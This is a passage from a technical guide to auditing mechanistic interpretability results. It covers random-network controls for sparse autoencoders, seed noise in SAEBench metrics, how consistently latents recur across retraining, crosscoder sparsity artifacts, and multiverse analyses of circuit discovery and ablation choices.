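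The soft-frozen version came closest to normal SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE of the same type. In a test of 200 latents, automated descriptions of its latents predicted their activity with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. It also matched or beat the trained SAE at editing single facts, such as moving Paris to Japan while leaving its language French.

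But a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction $d$ at that limit can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,s$$

where $r$ is its random starting point and $s$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size. Almost any feature is therefore nearly perpendicular to $r$, and $d$ can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. The soft-frozen result shows that directions can score well while staying far from the ones that full training would find. It doesn't show that an SAE scores well without learning its directions.

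The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test of that, and it did clearly worse on two measures. It explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, where trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. But when the single best latent was used to detect a concept, the frozen-decoder SAE matched the trained one at 0.70 in one typical setting, where chance is 0.50. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. Even this SAE had a trained encoder, so its latents could learn when to be active.

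Korznikov and colleagues also ran the opposite test, on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Explained variance can therefore be fairly high when an SAE's directions are close to random, and it can stay high when the SAE misses most of the true features. The next section covers Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which reports problems with two other common SAE metrics.

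### Circuits for a task the model never learned

Researchers often find circuits by pruning, which means searching for the smallest set of components that still does a task when everything else is switched off. In 2025, a team at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero and found that pruning these models gave small circuits that people could read. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program reproduced the main results and then tested whether the circuits were faithful, that is, whether they show how the full model does the task.

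One null control altered a task in which the model continues a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with the pronoun that fits the name. In the altered task, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a rule no model would have learned from ordinary text. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the circuit's size carries some information. But the search can evidently build a mechanism from parts that the full model uses for something else.

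Another test used sentences with two names, where the final "him" or "her" refers to the first person. The researcher pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get these right by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun for 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those produced circuits that got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

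These results count against the pruning method and leave open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. They may also depend on the replication's choice to set removed nodes to zero. The OpenAI team set them to their average values, which gives larger circuits that may be more faithful.

A random network doesn't help with the two-name problem, because the full model can do the task and the question is how. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input $X$ (0 or 1) to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only $B$. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't settle the question, but intervening on the nodes does. If the auditor sets $B$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with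 only $A$ predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every such result. The section on alternative analysis choices covers a further check, comparison with random circuits of the same size.

### When the control is unfair

A control can be too easy to beat. Suppose the activations at some layer vary almost entirely within 100 of their 2,304 dimensions. A random direction has on average only 4% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions, so a push along it moves the activation within them by only about a fifth of the push's length. A feature's direction will probably beat a random one at equal norm, even if the feature is not special. A fairer control draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which is one of the options Korznikov and colleagues used for their random vectors.

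Searching more thoroughly in the real analysis than in the control has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 latents and kept the ten that worked best. If the effects of 1,000 useless directions followed a bell curve, the largest would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Comparing a latent selected this way with a single random direction would therefore be very weak evidence. The auditor should test as many random directions as there were candidates, and select among them by the same rule. Likewise, if the analyst chose the steering strength or the probe's settings to suit the real network, the auditor should tune them separately for the random network, because its activations may be on a different scale.

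Other controls are too hard to beat because they keep part of what is being tested. A network with random layers but trained embeddings still contains what the embeddings learned. It is the right control for a claim that the layers compute something, but a claim that the whole model has learned something needs random embeddings too. In the part-of-speech test, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

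The purpose of the analysis also matters. Someone who wants to use a latent to detect insults needs to know whether it works on new text, and she may not care that a latent from a random network would also work. That fact matters a great deal if she claims that the model has learned the concept of an insult.

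## Checking the metrics and the learned features for random variation

Besides running null controls, an auditor needs to know how much a genuine result would change if the researchers reran everything. Some of that change is seed noise, which is variation that comes only from the random numbers used in training or evaluation.

An auditor can repeat the work in three ways. She can re-score the same SAE using the same test with a new seed, which may change the texts the test draws or the latents it picks to label. She can retrain the SAE from new random weights. She can also change the training objective, for example by replacing a penalty on large activations with TopK. Two published SAEs often differ in both seed and objective, so re-scoring alone will understate how far their scores could differ by chance.

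### Scoring one SAE five times

Researchers often use SAEBench, the source of Heimersheim's comparison scores, to decide which of two SAEs is better. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six of its tests. Two of the tests train probes on a few latents, one using 5 datasets and the other 113. Another scores automated labels for latents, and RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others. The remaining two remove latents and measure the effect on a probe.

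Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with probes for several related classes, such as four professions. It removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one of the probes. The score is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall for the others, so it is high when the removal harms only that probe. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data in which, say, every doctor is a man. It removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much this narrows the accuracy gap between the biased probe and an unbiased one.

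Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise from the test.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
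| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when someone scores two SAEs once each. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a single score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With $s$ known exactly, a 95% test would multiply this by 1.96. Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, so he used the larger multiplier from the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

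$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For TPP with 50 latents removed, $3.93 \times 0.021$ is about 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. If another SAE scored 0.170 in a single run, its score would be about 80% higher than that average, but the gap of 0.076 is below 0.083 and could still be due to random variation.

Averaging several runs reduces the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$. This is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. His appendix gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from the formula and would make a comparison look more certain than it is. For the TPP example, the correct thresholds are about 0.048 and 0.031.

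The thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs, so an auditor should measure the noise on the SAEs she is comparing. Chanin writes that the noise varies up to about twofold between the four SAEs he re-scored, but his tables show larger differences. For TPP with 50 latents removed, $s$ was 0.003 on a Llama SAE and 0.025 on a smaller Gemma SAE, which would give thresholds of 0.012 and 0.098.

### Following SAEs through training

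A test without noise is still useless if it gives every SAE the same score. Chanin therefore trained four SAEs of clearly different designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 snapshots of each. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens. The other two were Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries are nested so that the first few thousand latents must give a usable reconstruction on their own.

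Reconstruction and most of the other scores improved during training. TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents removed, but rose for all four at the standard setting of ten, so Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training is too broad. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting, also ten. More training doesn't necessarily improve every property of an SAE, but someone who relied on these scores would sometimes have preferred a barely trained SAE to a finished one.

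A second group of SAEs is closer to what researchers usually compare. It consists of four Matryoshka variants that differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step samples, from one to four. Chanin trained every variant with three seeds and scored nine snapshots of each run after a warm-up period. For each of 34 scores, he then calculated the share of the variance that came from the variant:

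$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the averages of the four variants, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ is the variance within a training run. In simulations of pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 0.20: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two versions of the 113-dataset probing test, and one RAVEL score.

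The simulated noise was independent from one snapshot to the next, but real snapshots from the same run share a seed. An ordinary analysis of variance on the published shares, which allows for this, supports six of the seven scores. The exception is the RAVEL score, whose $F$ of about 2.9 is below the 4.1 needed for significance at 5%. A few scores that missed Chanin's cut-off would pass this test, so the exact count depends on the method.

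For the five-dataset probing test with one latent, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%. Re-scoring the same SAEs more often would not reduce the variance from the seed, because SAEs trained from different seeds score differently. For nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different with each seed. Chanin does not count this as further evidence, since three random picks from four variants would all differ 38% of the time.

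The four variants may be almost equally good, in which case a test that cannot separate them is working properly. The reconstruction measures ranked them in the same order with every seed, so the variants differ in some way, but perhaps not in a way that matters for interpretation.

### Comparing the scores with known features

To find out whether a high score means a good SAE, Chanin used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, matched their directions to those of the known features, and measured each SAE's quality by the average cosine similarity. The table shows how well three tests ranked the SAEs by that measure. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relationship, and a negative value means better SAEs tend to score worse.

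| Test | Setting | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | 1 latent | +0.70 |
| Probing for single features | 16 latents | +0.49 |
| TPP | 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 latents removed | +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 latents removed | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

An artificial SAE that used the true features perfectly scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs in Chanin's test, although SCR looks reasonable when it removes ten latents. When he changed how the artificial activations were made, SCR's correlation at the same setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so chance could explain part of the range.

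Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR and considers the 113-dataset probing test the most reliable of the six. But that test doesn't evaluate the decoder, because probes, like automated labels, use only the latents' activity. When he permuted a real SAE's decoder, the probing score stayed at 0.881, while SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and a RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A researcher who wants to steer with latents therefore also needs a test of the decoder.

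The audit has other limits. The known features were synthetic, and RAVEL and automated labelling could not run on them because both need real language. The probing tasks on the synthetic data were new, so they are better evidence about the general method than about the particular 113 datasets. All the SAEs that Chanin followed through training came from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and he trained each of the four designs with one seed. He is the audit's only author and helped create the synthetic benchmark, but he released his code and the SAEs, so other researchers can check the work.

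### Matching latents after retraining

A retrained SAE can get the same score as the original without containing the same latents. If a paper's claim concerns one particular latent, whether that latent reappears matters more than the score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same texts in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

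The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 17 in one may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing. They paired the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

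Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the fraction of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the best match for a direction among 16,384 random ones would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 can still differ substantially, because about half of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, addresses this by reporting the share of matches above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

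Latents without a partner often had good automated labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. An analyst who had trained only the second SAE would not have found this latent and could not have told from her results that it was missing.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They suggest this probably contributed to an earlier finding that latents in neighbouring layers match well. An auditor should check for shared seeds before treating matches between SAEs as evidence about the model.

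### Why reports of consistency disagree

Papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency routinely, and show that TopK SAEs on language-model activations can reach a consistency score of 0.80. This score is the average cosine over all matched pairs of latents, so it doesn't contradict an overlap of 30%. If 60% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 40% had 0.5, the average would be 0.77, but only 60% of the latents would count as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for each pair of SAEs, along with a stricter count that also requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree.

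Results also conflict on which SAEs are most consistent. On synthetic data, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true features far better than a standard SAE (0.97 against 0.63). On language models, however, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the activations) shared more latents than TopK SAEs. The synthetic test gave TopK an ideal setting, with 16 latents for 16 true features and the correct number of active latents, but nobody knows these numbers for a real model.

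Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide the most detailed evidence on language models. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent recurred, on average, in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than the 42% for Pythia partly because they compared only decoder directions, and partly because their SAEs were half the size. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

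They call these two groups stable and unstable. The unstable latents matter less to the model's predictions. Because they were active less than half as often as the stable ones, the team removed four times as many of them for a fair comparison. Removing the stable latents still damaged both reconstructions and predictions much more. Automated labels for unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often (38.9% versus 11.3%), while labels for stable latents more often described phrases or broader meanings.

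Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of the activation space. In a synthetic test, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost every time, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because different seeds divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, unstable latents from one SAE spanned almost the same subspace as those from another. However, that subspace is large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole activation space. The team also accepts that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

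They then ran the same test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents recurred across seeds, even though the automated labels could still score highly. Seed consistency can therefore reveal a difference that the labelling scores in the previous section did not.

### What consistency costs

Longer training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE has a larger effect, often at the cost of worse reconstructions:

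| SAE on GPT-2 | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

One partial remedy is to pool the latents of many SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from those that recur most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires training the source SAEs first. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead changes how a single SAE learns. It identifies the separate encoder and decoder as one source of instability, and reports more consistent dictionaries for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

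An auditor can also check one published latent by retraining the SAE a few times, but this gives only a rough answer. If the latent recurs in all three of three retrainings, its true recurrence rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. Showing that it recurs at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row. The experiments above kept the training texts in the same order, so they leave out any variation that comes from the data.

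If the latent does not recur, its measured effects on the model remain valid, and steering along its direction will do the same thing as before. The failure to recur is evidence against the stronger claim that the direction is a distinct unit in the model's computation. Broader findings can also hold when individual latents do not recur. In *PhysSAE*, a measure of where causal effects were concentrated stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks, even though individual dictionary entries changed between SAE seeds.

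### When the training objective creates the finding

Retraining with new seeds cannot expose an error that the training objective produces every time. A clear example involves crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 to compare two models, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent $j$ has a single activity $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$.

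If the base direction shrinks to zero length, the latent contributes only to the chat model's reconstruction. Researchers called such latents "chat-only" and suggested that they were concepts the model had learned during fine-tuning. A histogram of the relative lengths showed three distinct groups: base-only, shared and chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced much of this pattern to the penalty in the training objective:

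$$\sum_j f_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a concept shared by the base and chat models look chat-only in at least two ways. In the first, called complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty removes it there. Suppose an activation contains an amount $a$ of the concept and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $c$, with a loss of $(a-c)^2 + \lambda c$. The loss is smallest when $c = a - \lambda/2$, or when $c = 0$ if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept of size 2 in the chat model shrinks to 1.5, while the same concept at size 0.4 in the base model disappears. The missing 0.4 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

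The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses separate latents for the same concept in the two models. If both directions have length 1, a shared latent with activation $f$ adds $f(1+1) = 2f$ to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together add $f + f = 2f$, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared one. BatchTopK instead limits the number of active latents, which favours sharing because a shared latent counts as one and the separate pair counts as two. BatchTopK also removes the direct penalty on the length of each direction.

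To detect false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues scaled each latent's chat direction to best fit each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's scaling factor to the chat model's is near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. They also computed this ratio separately for the reconstruction errors, to detect complete shrinkage, and for the reconstructions, to detect decoupling.

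A crosscoder trained with the original penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. Another group's crosscoders, trained with the same kind of penalty, showed similar problems, which would be expected if the objective caused them. When the crosscoder was trained with BatchTopK instead, most chat-only latents passed.

The team then tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that ranked as most chat-specific by direction length closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of an answer, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty,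 the team could identify the important latents using the new ratios but not direction length, and those latents worked nearly as well as the ones from BatchTopK.

The original crosscoder's results mixed real differences between the models with many false ones. The two crosscoders captured the same amount of chat behaviour overall, and the repaired version contained latents with clear meanings, such as ones for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model, and several kinds of harmful request. But the team studied only the middle layers of small models, and much of the chat behaviour remained in the reconstruction error. Even the repaired crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from an old one it started using in new situations.

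## Repeating the analysis with other defensible choices

An analysis can have no bugs, match its paper exactly and still give a result that another competent analyst would not get. Suppose an analyst ranks latents by how active they are on sarcastic texts of 20 tokens each. Latent A has an activation of 1 on every token, while latent B has an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the rest. If she averages over tokens, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. If she takes the highest activation, A scores 1 and B scores 10. Both methods are reasonable, but a reader who learns only that B ranked first can't tell that the ranking depended on the method. Correcting for multiple tests would not help, because she may have run only one analysis.

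A multiverse analysis repeats an analysis with every combination of defensible choices, each called a specification, and reports how the conclusion varies. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method in psychology in 2016. Three ways of scoring latents, two layers, two SAEs and four sets of prompts already give 48 specifications.

### Thousands of ways to find one circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the method to circuit discovery, in which software searches a model for the circuit behind a behaviour. EU law requires developers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale asked whether two analysts with the same model and software would write compatible documents.

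The model was GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to supply the right name, as in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts about John and Mary. The software scores each of the model's 32,491 edges, the connections between its components, by estimating how much the output would change without it. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring edges. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published code:

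| Choice | Options | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | The quantity that the edge scores measure |
| Ablation | 7 | What replaces the activation on a removed edge |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | Which altered prompts supply the replacements |
| Metric | 4 | How to judge whether a circuit is good enough |
| Threshold | 3 | How good it has to be |
| Prompt variant | 2 | The form of the test sentences |
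| Random seed | 5 | Which prompts enter the sample |

Two of the ablations do not use corrupted prompts, so the grid has 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time because the software library computed a squared error against an integer target, which its code could not handle. Mahale left the fault in place because the library was part of the test, and ran the other 15,840 specifications.

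No circuit passed the threshold in 8,279 of these specifications (52.3%), which left 7,561. Comprehensiveness measures how much performance suffers when the circuit is missing, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit does alone. Only 13 of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness were lost, compared with 3,083 of those that used sufficiency. Comprehensiveness, one of four metrics, therefore accounted for more than half of the remaining circuits.

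A short program then generated a claim about each circuit, stating whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, based on its number of components. There are nine possible claims.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to claim $c$, it is

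$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims. There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs of analyses, and both support the same claim in $5\times4 + 3\times2 + 2\times1 = 28$ of them. The flip rate is $1 - 28/90$, or about 0.69. Half the analyses support the leading claim, but two analyses picked at random would disagree more than two thirds of the time.

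In Mahale's multiverse, 73.2% of pairs of specifications led to different claims. If all nine claims had been equally common, the figure would have been about 89%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications. The second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%.

Making everyone use the same metric lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. However, the 59.4% mostly reflects one metric, comprehensiveness, which rejected so few circuits that it accounts for about 77% of the pairs behind that figure.

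Mahale proposes that a company file a claim only if a large majority of specifications agree on it. The most lenient version requires 80% agreement. Even a simplified statement with two versions reached only 72.9%.

### How circuit size distorts the comparison

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of all the edges found in either circuit. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and if one circuit is 25 times as large as another, they cannot share more than 4% even when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Mahale's published counts imply that about 47% of all pairs differ in size by at least that much. The median would therefore have been low almost regardless of which edges the software chose, so it is weak evidence that the analysts found entirely different mechanisms.

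Size also explains much of the conflict between the two leading claims. Circuits with 10,000 edges account for about two thirds of the specifications behind the most common claim, while the sparse circuits in late layers are small by definition. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, leaving only the layers, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. The rate varied widely by circuit size. Claims disagreed in about 45% of pairs of circuits with 10 edges and in no pairs with 5,000 or more.

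Pooling circuits of different sizes can mislead, as the comparison with random circuits shows. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and ran them through the same program. With all sizes pooled, claims from the random circuits differed in 67.7% of pairs, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable, with claims differing in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for the random ones.

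This happens because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components of the model, so every large random circuit yields the same claim, whatever its size. Discovered circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges are concentrated in fewer components, so their claims still vary. Four fifths of the pairs in the pooled comparison combine circuits of different sizes, and in those pairs the large random circuits look stable because they all yield the same claim.

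Even at equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones only up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the discovered circuits disagreed in 43 to 57% of pairs, compared with at most 14% for the random circuits. The random circuits agree at those sizes only because they cover the whole model.

These results come from one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the paper appeared, and it is unclear whether larger models would have a higher or lower flip rate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) offers some broader support. Across three tasks and three model architectures, small changes in the data or settings often led to a substantially different circuit.

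### What an ablation asks of a circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a single circuit can get very different faithfulness scores depending on how researchers test it. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. They have to decide, among other things, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, at which tokens to do so, and what to replace the original activations with. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

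They re-tested a circuit for the IOI task that other researchers had found by hand. Its published score was 87%, meaning that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. With other reasonable settings, scores went above 100% or below 0%. Ablating single edges at the tokens the circuit specifies, which fits the original hypothesis best, gave a median well above 100%. The score also rose when they averaged the replacement activations over more prompts. In a forum post of the same title, they report that averaging over about four prompts reproduced the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

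The result can also depend on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentages are calculated. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 1 on one prompt and by 4 on another, while the circuit's margins are 2 and 3. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 75%, which average 137.5%. The original team averaged first, and the other order gave a substantially higher score.

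Some of these settings change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose exact program they knew. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge looks unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the position, which the program needs. Earlier researchers had counted this edge as part of the true circuit while testing discovery methods that swap in activations from other prompts, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When the methods were scored against the correct circuit for this kind of ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

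Two ablations may answer different questions, so an auditor should be careful about treating them as alternatives. For the IOI task, Miller and colleagues recommend setting activations to zero if the circuit should include the part that causes the model to output a name at all. Mean ablation, which substitutes an average activation, suits someone who wants only the part that selects the right name.

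### Whether different circuits do different things

Two circuits can share few edges and still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to give the next word. They ran the task with words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and with a mixture of all four. Three runs of each of these five versions on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

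In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared about 37% of their edges on average, but two circuits from the same band shared only about 39%. Makou and colleagues then added the edges that appeared for only one band to the edges common to all bands. The added edges helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as the band they came from. A core of edges shared by most bands reached at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

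If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, a high flip rate would only show that the software picks one of many equivalent circuits. As evidence against this, Mahale reports that two circuits were, on average, both right or both wrong on 60% of the prompts. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means that two circuits agree no more often than their overall accuracy would produce by chance.

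This reply doesn't settle the matter. The smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. We can't learn from circuits that fail at the task whether successful ones work alike. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so a low kappa for them mainly reflects failures on different prompts. By contrast, nearly all of Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. A fairer test would keep only the specifications whose circuits perform well, then swap parts between those circuits.

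Differences between analyses sometimes reflect real differences in how the model works. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of one task can fail on each other's prompts, which suggests that the model uses more than one mechanism. An auditor who finds two different circuits should test each one on the data that produced the other before drawing conclusions from how much they overlap.

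Stability also depends on how detailed the claim is. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows the IOI circuit through the training of several Pythia models. The attention heads that did a given job changed over time, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A claim about the algorithm could therefore remain true under variations that would make a claim about one head false.

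### Two explanations of one small network

Analysts also choose what kind of explanation to look for. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute that arose from this choice, about small networks that learn group composition. Such a network receives two operations, such as two ways of rearranging five objects, and has to name the single operation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

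In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and in effect multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposed instead that the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. Both papers passed peer review, though their conclusions conflicted.

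The same evidence can fit both accounts. A 5 × 5 matrix can represent each rearrangement of five objects, with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the first object moves to third place and a 0 there otherwise. The rearrangements that move the first object to third place form a coset, so a neuron that tracks this entry also distinguishes that coset from all other rearrangements. One analyst could report that the neuron tracks a matrix entry, and another that it detects a coset.

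Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that both papers were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Wu and colleagues also used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. An explanation that omits an important part of the mechanism can guarantee only a low accuracy, so researchers can use such proofs to compare rival explanations.

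Varying the settings of either earlier analysis might never have exposed the problem, since each tested only for its own kind of structure. The auditor has to include the rival explanation among the alternatives and test both on the same networks. She may still be unable to settle on one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) checked every candidate explanation in networks small enough to allow it and found that many met the field's usual criteria.

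### Choosing a small set of variations

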